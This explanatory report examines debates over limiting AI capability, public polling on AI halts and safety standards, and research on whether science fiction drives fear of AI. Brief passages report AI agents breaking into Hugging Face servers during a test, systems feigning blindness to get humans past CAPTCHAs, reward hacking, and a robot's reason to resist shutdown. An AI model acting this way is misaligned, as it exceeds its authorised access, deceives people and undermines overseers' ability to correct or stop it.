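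In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use a new capability immediately. How much damage they do depends on whether the capability helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

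The main example in the case against a set limit is software that searches automatically for security flaws. For years, some of these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and the tools became a standard part of security work. To guard against biological weapons, governments could track dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so these measures help whether or not AI supplied the instructions.

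Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI itself would be much harder to maintain than restrictions on nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is difficult to produce and hide. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of the wrong hands would have to control open models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It might need to do the same for the next powerful technology.

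Opponents of a set limit support their case with the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Courts and later governments removed most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Another argument for resilience is that measures such as better hospital security are useful even if predictions about the future are wrong. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their 2025 essay that drastic measures against superintelligence will "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

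Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and they do not expect a smooth transition. Short restrictions on access might give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies and legislatures to work together, which the US federal government does badly. A ban on a few companies is simpler, which is part of its appeal.

The argument that rivals will catch up works best against attempts to keep existing capabilities secret. A worldwide halt on training would leave rivals no new frontier to catch up with, at least until someone found a cheaper way to train a model. The July attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for a theory based on deployment, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had used them. Resilience would not help against the permanent catastrophe that supporters of a capability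 limit fear.

### The harms AI already does

When the 2023 letter called for a pause, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected what companies were already doing to people. They wanted rules about transparency and accountability instead. One of those colleagues, Margaret Mitchell, later co-wrote the argument against fully autonomous agents, so people concerned about present harms can still support some limits.

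Gebru had measured one of these harms herself in 2018, when she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* (2026) lists other problems that critics say talk of catastrophe obscures, including the surveillance of workers, deepfakes, the energy AI uses and the concentration of power in a few companies. All of these can happen without a machine rebelling, as when an employer tracks staff with software he fully controls.

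Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their book *The AI Con*, arguing that "AI" is mainly a marketing term. In Vesti.bg's *Пророчеството на „Космическа одисея“*, Bender says that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and that companies use it to ask venture capitalists for money. On this view, a law against superintelligence would take the companies' advertising at face value. Andreessen disagrees with these critics about almost everything and dismisses much of their concern about bias as censorship, but he makes a similar point about motives. He says that people who claim their own invention could destroy the world are also claiming that it is very important.

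Suspicion about motives is not evidence about whether the danger is real, and an engineer with shares in her company may still be right about its product. Bender's objection to the term was also more persuasive before AI agents began working for days without help. A judge could decide whether an agent broke into a server without deciding whether it was intelligent.

Qubit replies that present and future harms don't exclude each other, and that the question is how to divide attention, research money and regulators' time between them. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether these harms compete for public attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. Surveys of the public cannot measure the competition for legislators'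 time, however. A senator who spends a month on a superintelligence bill has a month less for a bill about workplace surveillance.

### Whether the fear comes from films

People in several of these groups say that fiction has shaped the fear of AI:

- Andreessen defines what AI is not as killer robots "like you see in the movies".
- LeCun told the Financial Times that films like *The Terminator* had conditioned people to see superintelligent AI as a threat, according to Business Insider. In Seoul he called an AI takeover mere science fiction.
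- Ed Finn, who studies science fiction and technology, wrote in the New York Times that imagining killer robots is "a dangerous way to think about A.I." The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young quote him in Good Authority, where they doubt that such films affect most people's views.
- A German column of 22 August 2026, Walsroder Zeitung's *Hasta la vista, Terminator!* (2026), makes the claim in its headline, which says that science fiction made us afraid of AI.

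Gebru also thinks fiction matters. "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking," she says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. But saying that films influence people is different from saying that there is nothing to fear. People who use the claim to dismiss the fear seem to reason like this:

1. The public's fear of AI resembles the plots of films.
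2. Those plots are unrealistic.
3. So the fear is unfounded.

The first premise is only partly true. The German column mentions lost jobs, deepfakes and a diluted culture before raising the question of whether AI could take over as it does in *The Terminator*. People can worry about losing their jobs to software without getting the idea from science fiction.

The argument works only if people fear AI because of the films. Even where the fear resembles the films, the resemblance does not show that the films caused it. Samuel Butler worried in 1863, decades before cinema, that machines would replace humans. The films and the fear could both come from an older worry about creating something stronger than ourselves.

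Even if the causal premise is true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a tourist knows about tsunamis only from a disaster film full of mistakes. She sees the sea draw back suddenly and runs for high ground. Her belief that a tsunami is coming rests on an unreliable source, but it is true, and running is the right decision. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

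A better version of the argument is that if people fear AI only because of films, and films are not evidence about AI, then those people have no good reason for their fear. The fear could still be correct, like the tourist's belief, but a legislator would have less reason to act on it. This version depends on the word "only", since it fails if anyone has a better reason to be afraid.

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, Timothy B. Lee compares predictions about AI with film plots. Films often skip the months of work needed to make an invention useful, because that would be dull to watch. Lee finds the same gap in predictions that an AI could become superintelligent within days, since each new version of a model takes a long time to train. His objection is based on training time, so it would be just as strong if there were no films about AI.

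### Whether the experts have better reasons

Researchers who warn about AI say their reasons come from their work. Yoshua Bengio was optimistic about AI for years and changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared, according to Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *Mensch und KI*. *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old by then, so it does not explain the timing well. The computer scientist Michael Cohen worries about how developers train AI models. A system that learns to maximise a reward has an incentive to get it in ways its designers did not intend, and being able to act online gives it more ways to do so. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff describes tests in which AI systems pretended to be blind so that people would solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

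In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence gives a creature the means to reach a goal but does not supply the goal. They say humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and AI never went through natural selection. Stuart Russell replies that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

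LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). He blamed the July attack on badly designed test environments and said the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked. But nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face. LeCun can fairly say that better security would have stopped them. The two sides disagree about whether it would stop a much more capable system, and neither can settle that with a story or an incident from 2026.

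Films may also have influenced which dangers researchers chose to study, since many of them grew up with HAL and Skynet. That would not discredit their results, because other researchers can repeat an experiment on deception whatever inspired it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and other chemists judged the idea by experiment.

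The reply is stronger when nobody can run the experiment. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is relying on judgement, and a lifetime of films might have raised her estimate. Qubit cites a 2024 European study in which experts' fields and their general optimism or pessimism influenced how they saw the future. But such influences are a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That would not refute their essay, and a love of *The Terminator* would not refute Bengio's arguments.

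## What the public says it wants

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down and to meet safety standards that someone else sets. Far fewer want development to stop, though the share depends on the question asked. In polls from June to September 2026, support for some kind of halt ranged from 21% to 68%.

### What Americans said in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of American adults published on 30 September, 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

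Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

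CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about particular dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

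That 33% is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73%, but the two questions measure different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival and still not call the risk high. The share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, 38%, is much closer to the ABC figure. Either poll supports the claim that about a third of Americans take the risk of extinction very seriously.

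The best-supported finding is that people will accept slower progress in return for safety. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Gallup asked a similar question in spring 2025, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which about 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

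None of these questions specified the size of the tradeoff. "Slower" could mean a delay of three months or thirty years, and respondents did not have to weigh safety against, say, a cancer drug that arrives a decade late. The answers therefore show which way people lean, but not how much they would give up for safety.

### How support for a halt depends on the alternatives

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill in the week after its announcement. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Respondents had to give a single answer for both the pause and the permanent ban, so some supporters may have wanted only the pause.

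The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more informative because its 1,007 likely voters, surveyed on 10 and 11 June, had to choose between two policies at a time. One policy would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Another would make companies build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. The third was no regulation.

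| Choice offered | Halt or ban | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar bill (Data for Progress) | 68% | 25% oppose |
| Conditional ban or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% | 17% no regulation |
| Stop, slow down or two other options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% | 47% slow down |
| Conditional ban or mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% standards |

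One voter could give all the majority answers in this table without changing her mind. Suppose she likes mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. She chooses the ban when the only alternative is no regulation, and the standards when they are an option. She also supports the Sanders–Casar bill, because a support-or-oppose question implicitly compares it with current law, and the United States has few federal rules on AI.

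Polls on data centres follow the same pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data centre rather than accept one with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. In early September, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters about data centres nationally. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61% opposed building them but only 38% supported a total ban on further construction.

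Support for a halt is also high when people judge each proposal separately. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and published by the Future of Life Institute. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. At least a third must have supported both, although a company cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. They may have approved of anything safer than what companies do now.

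The AI Policy Institute's pairs have weaknesses too. The standards option included safeguards that stop AI from evading human control, which people who support a ban think nobody knows how to build. A respondent who believes such safeguards exist has little reason to want a ban, since she can have both safety and progress. The no-regulation option was also unusually extreme, because it made users responsible for all illegal activity. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose a cap, want governments to do more than that.

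Advocates can cite a real poll to claim that two-thirds of voters want a pause and a ban, and opponents can cite one to claim that only a fifth do. When a milder option is available, three in ten or fewer choose a halt. Many of the others would accept a halt if they thought the alternative was to do nothing.

### Sponsors with a stake

Some of the most detailed polls come from organisations that campaign on the subject. AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* says that Daniel Colson founded the institute to advocate oversight that reduces catastrophic risks from AI. The institute's June 2026 survey had six forced-choice questions with a regulated option, and the regulated option, which was closest to the institute's own position, won all six. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes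 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who calls the results "our polling" and asks Congress for legislation. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the public about superhuman AI weeks before calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

A sponsor can influence a survey's results through the wording of its questions. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, then gave examples, including nuclear and biological weapons and the blackmail of users. About 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. A respondent who had heard of a single blackmail case could say yes, so the answer is weak evidence of what she expects to happen or wants done about it.

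Polls by universities and news organisations suggest that the sponsors did not create the concern. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% wanted compulsory government review of the most capable models and 22% wanted voluntary review. That majority was smaller than the one Quinnipiac University Poll found for independent standards. The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight different wordings, and a majority supported it each time, ranging from 59% to 78%. Wording had a larger effect on support for a ban, which varied by 42 points, from a large majority to a small minority.

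### How much respondents know

People may also not understand what they are being asked about. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or cannot do, and 24% got at least 12 right. Most knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

People who scored well on the test were more cautious. Among high scorers, 71% thought that AI as able as human experts should never be built, or should be built only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, compared with 45% of low scorers. This makes it hard to attribute the caution to ignorance, but the test asked about deception and resistance to shutdown, so a high score may partly reflect having heard warnings about AI.

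Other measures of knowledge give mixed results. In the same survey, 52% of people who worked in AI and 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, the highest shares of any group listed, although the workers also stand to gain from it. Quinnipiac published an earlier poll of 1,397 adults, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), in March. In that poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited.

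### What people want on capability

The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest to asking how capable AI should become. It described two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, such as treating patients and running research projects. "Superhuman" AI significantly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and can design better AI and outmanoeuvre human organisations.

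About 57% opposed developing expert-level AI, such as a system as good as a doctor, under current conditions. Only about seven points more, 64%, opposed superhuman AI, which would be far beyond any human, including 30% who thought nobody should ever build it. Respondents also saw benefits in both. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI according to 83% of them, a larger share than named any of its risks as a good reason not to.

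The comparison does not isolate capability, though, because the definition of expert-level AI begins with "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals". A respondent who would welcome an expert system that only gives advice had no way to say so. The description of superhuman AI also included many researchers' view that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which could have alarmed respondents about both kinds of AI.

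In response to a shorter question from the AI Policy Institute, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. The forced-choice questions, where respondents have to turn something down, are better evidence, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them and few would argue for building something uncontrollable.

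### What people want on autonomy

Polls show broad support for human control of AI but little about how much control people want. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Even a level 5 agent, the most autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale, has an off switch, so a person could support both the switch and almost complete autonomy. AP-NORC's phrase "under human control" is also vague, since it covers everything from approving each payment to having a law about AI.

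Quinnipiac's March poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven to be more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Eighty percent found it unacceptable to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. On using AI to select military targets, 36% supported it and 51% opposed it.

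The answers about scans suggest that people value human involvement for more than accuracy. They might want someone to explain the result or take responsibility for it. Or they might just doubt the proof, since only 21% in the same poll trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time.

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% said humans and 33% said autonomous agents. CBS News also found more concern about misuse by humans, but most of its respondents worried about AI acting on its own too, so the 33% doesn't measure how many people fear autonomous agents.

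This order matters for choosing between limits. A rule against autonomous agents does not stop a criminal who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon and then builds it himself. Limiting capability might, and so might restricting who can use the most capable models. However, respondents were comparing dangers, and nobody asked them which limit they thought would help.

None of these polls measures support for letting an agent spend money, send messages or run code without approval. None compares support for the same highly capable system with and without a human approving its actions. A pollster could make that comparison by giving each respondent one of four descriptions of a system, with expert or superhuman ability and with or without human approval. The differences in support would show how much each feature matters. Weapons questions show that clear wording is possible. The Program for Public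 Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland asked about weapons that can fire "without a direct human command", which a respondent can picture without knowing anything about AI.

None of these surveys seems to include a threshold for training compute. That may be sensible, because few people could have a view on whether 10²⁴ operations is too many. Voters can decide how much risk to accept, but they would probably leave someone else to set the threshold.

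Polls don't clearly show whom the public would choose to oversee AI. In the December Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Yet in September 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's respondents preferred international scientific organisations, which have no power to stop a company from training a model.

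### Most of the change came in 2023

The longest useful polling series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
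| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern has stayed about the same since then, although AI systems have changed a great deal. The 2021 question had slightly different wording, but that does not explain the increase, which came later.

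Before that jump, few people seem to have worried much about a takeover. In a 2022 survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, 52% of respondents named AI taking over the world as the least important worry about AI, and 5% named the loss of jobs, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023).

By spring 2023, well before the incidents of 2026, many people already wanted AI development to slow down. In April, shortly after the open letter, almost 70% of respondents told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports a May Quinnipiac poll in which 54% said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. Quinnipiac's 2026 question is too different to show whether the share who see a threat has risen. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies —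 want for AI* describes a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute later in 2023, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

More recent changes mostly concern work and everyday life. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In September it was 53%, so the attack on Hugging Face in July and the warnings that followed made no visible difference. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period as the first increase. Pew asked about jobs over the next 20 years and recorded a smaller rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In its survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years.

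### Rising use and rising worry

People have been using AI more while thinking worse of it. In Quinnipiac polls, the share who said they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Fox News found that 48% of voters used AI at least monthly in December 2025, up six points from June. Over two years, the share who were extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points to 63%.

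People can use a chatbot regularly and still fear AI, because using it reflects a judgement about that chatbot, while the questions about survival concern future systems. Similarly, drivers who want speed limits still drive. One person's decision to stop using AI would also make no difference to how fast companies develop it, and it might put her at a disadvantage at work. In *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler described the same pressure to keep using machines.

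The two rising totals may also come from different people. Some of the new users may be enthusiastic while non-users become more worried. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and compare those who start using AI with those who do not.

People view AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society. In the October ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found the same gap in April 2026. In that poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped, but the figures for their own lives were almost even, at 30% and 26%.

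### Differences by party and age

In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By September 2026 Democrats were more worried. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

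The questions differ, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. One possible reason for the reversal is that people often adopt the positions of politicians they support. Trump, now president, has rejected calls to slow down, and two-thirds of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

The parties still agree about basic safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch. Even the Sanders–Casar bill, written by two progressives, had support from 63% of Republicans. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, in a report by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls the lack of polarisation "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else. They disagree more about whether to work with other countries. According to Fox News (2026), about 6 in 10 Democrats want the United States to coordinate with other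 countries on AI, while about 6 in 10 Republicans want it to act independently. This disagreement would be an obstacle to a treaty like MIRI's.

Polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In an Axios Harris poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. But AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60, and ABC found that 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Quinnipiac's March poll, overall concern hardly differed between generations.

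Chance alone cannot explain this. The AI Policy Institute's age groups had about 200 to 400 people each, which gives a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, far less than the 32-point gap it found. Recruitment may matter more. The institute used online panels that anyone can join, while AP-NORC selects its panel at random. Pew has found that panels open to anyone are especially unreliable for adults under 30, because some respondents click through without reading. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but that may not have removed the problem.

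Young adults may also have changed their minds recently. Gallup found that they cooled towards AI more than others in 2026, and the share of voters under 30 who told Fox News they were very or extremely worried rose by 13 points in two years. Their answers also depend on the subject. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z opposed AI selection of military targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%.

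### A low priority at the ballot box

A majority can want something without basing their votes on it. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reports that nearly 9 in 10 voters in the November 2026 exit polls called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News (2026) found that when voters picked one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

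AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the October poll cited by the Cato Institute, fewer than 1% put the subject first. Both results can be true, because voters who rate each issue separately can call many of them major but can put only one first. As with a ban, the result depends on whether people have to choose.

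Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument, a magazine with its own polls, argue that voters give the danger low priority because it stays theoretical until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Yank-Jacobs say opinion could then move quickly, and Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but he could picture the trucks running day and night on the motorway he knows.

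Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A legislator who votes against a popular limit therefore risks little, unless voters come to connect the issue with jobs or electricity bills.

### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In a Pew survey of adults in 25 countries in spring 2025, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. In many countries, the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

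Ipsos found even wider differences in its 2024 survey, in which 83% of respondents in China thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Part of this gap comes from the method. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole, so they may be the people who gain most from AI.

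Neither survey asked about limits on capability or autonomy, and a person who likes AI products might still want a ban on superintelligence. A British poll suggests that support for a ban extends beyond the United States. In January 2025, 60% of 2,344 British adults told YouGov that they would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored the poll. Like the American question about the Sanders–Casar bill, the British question does not show how many people would still want a ban if they could have strict safety standards instead.

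## Whether science fiction causes the fear of AI

Most Americans have seen a film about a dangerous machine. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of Americans had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It is therefore easy to find someone who has watched *The Terminator* and fears AI, but much harder to show that the film caused the fear.

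Researchers have tested whether science fiction causes fear of AI in two ways. Surveys compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little or none. In experiments, researchers show something from science fiction to a randomly chosen group, then compare its answers with those of a group that saw something else. Neither method has shown that science fiction makes the public as a whole much more afraid of AI, but it could still have a small effect, or one that builds up over a lifetime of watching.

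### Whether heavy viewers are more afraid

In a March 2020 survey of about 1,900 American adults, 67% of those who often watched science fiction favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it, according to an article from the University of Delaware. If films taught people to fear AI, frequent viewers should be less supportive than people who don't watch science fiction.

But the two groups differ in other ways too. Someone who loves gadgets may watch science fiction and support AI for the same reason. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed the same survey and controlled for age, sex, education, income, politics and interest in technology news, among other things. With these controls, viewers were no longer clearly more favourable. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition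 to AI) to 4 (strong support), each step up in viewing went with only 0.04 points more support, too little to rule out chance.

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. This was a better test of cause because the researchers could compare people who had held the same opinion in March. Those who watched more science fiction had not, on average, changed their opinion more by September. Technology news was a better predictor, and people who followed it almost every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable than people who rarely did.

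Two opposite patterns lie behind this average. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen science fiction viewers had a predicted score of 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30. But keen viewers who regularly talked about technology with friends, relatives or colleagues scored only 1.77, while those who never did scored 2.65. In the researchers' model, one step up in science fiction viewing changes a person's support by

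0.02 + (0.06 × *news*) − (0.09 × *talk*),

where *news* and *talk* are scores, starting at 0, for how often she follows and discusses technology. The average respondent scored 1.60 for news and 1.15 for talk, so the change for her is about 0.01 points, which is practically nothing.

Brewer and colleagues suspect that favourable news makes the dangers in films seem exaggerated, while conversations between fans dwell on the frightening films. Nobody recorded the conversations, so this is a guess. The patterns are also weak, and together with a similar one for news and conversation, they explain less than 1% of the variation in people's later opinions.

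The March survey also asked what came to mind first when people thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned a danger and 11% a work of science fiction, but only 1% mentioned both. Thirty-five of the 1,936 respondents named *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet. Those who mentioned fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else, and keen viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention a danger. This is some evidence against the idea that people get their reasons for fearing AI from films. However, many answers were only one word long, and a person who wrote "robots" may have been picturing the Terminator.

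Other researchers have found only a very small link between science fiction and fear. In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) review Liang and Lee's 2017 study of a representative sample of about 1,500 Americans. The correlation between watching science fiction and fearing autonomous robots and AI was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is 0.36%. Knowing how much science fiction a particular person watches is therefore almost no help in predicting how afraid they are, even if the whole link is causal.

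*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports on focus groups and an online survey of Americans. According to Duan and colleagues' summary, people who got information about AI from entertainment were 1.39 times as likely as others to believe that AI could take their jobs. If this figure is an odds ratio, which such studies usually report, and 50% of other people held the belief, then about 58% of this group would hold it. The belief is reasonable, so it may reflect knowledge as much as fear.

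Nader and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about AI on screen matched their beliefs about real AI. Either set of beliefs could cause the other. Someone who already expects machines to take over will probably find a film about a takeover more realistic.

Duan and colleagues conclude that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI", but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Several of the studies they review didn't measure whether fiction affected anyone. One sorts stories into categories, and another compares how Chinese and American newspapers covered a program that plays the board game Go. The review also gives the number of studies as eight in some places and nine in others, and apparently misattributes a survey result to an article on the ethics of robotics.

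People report a much larger effect when asked directly. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly. But the researchers recruited people through online forums about science fiction and AI, and then through their own contacts, and 41 of the respondents had doctorates. People are also poor judges of what shaped their opinions, and may remember one film vividly but forget a hundred news reports. Science fiction may also have influenced many respondents without frightening them, since 71 of the 121 expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives.

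### The phrase "killer robots"

Autonomous weapons are a good case for testing whether science fiction affects public attitudes, because campaigners against them borrow from it. The campaigners call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten the public.

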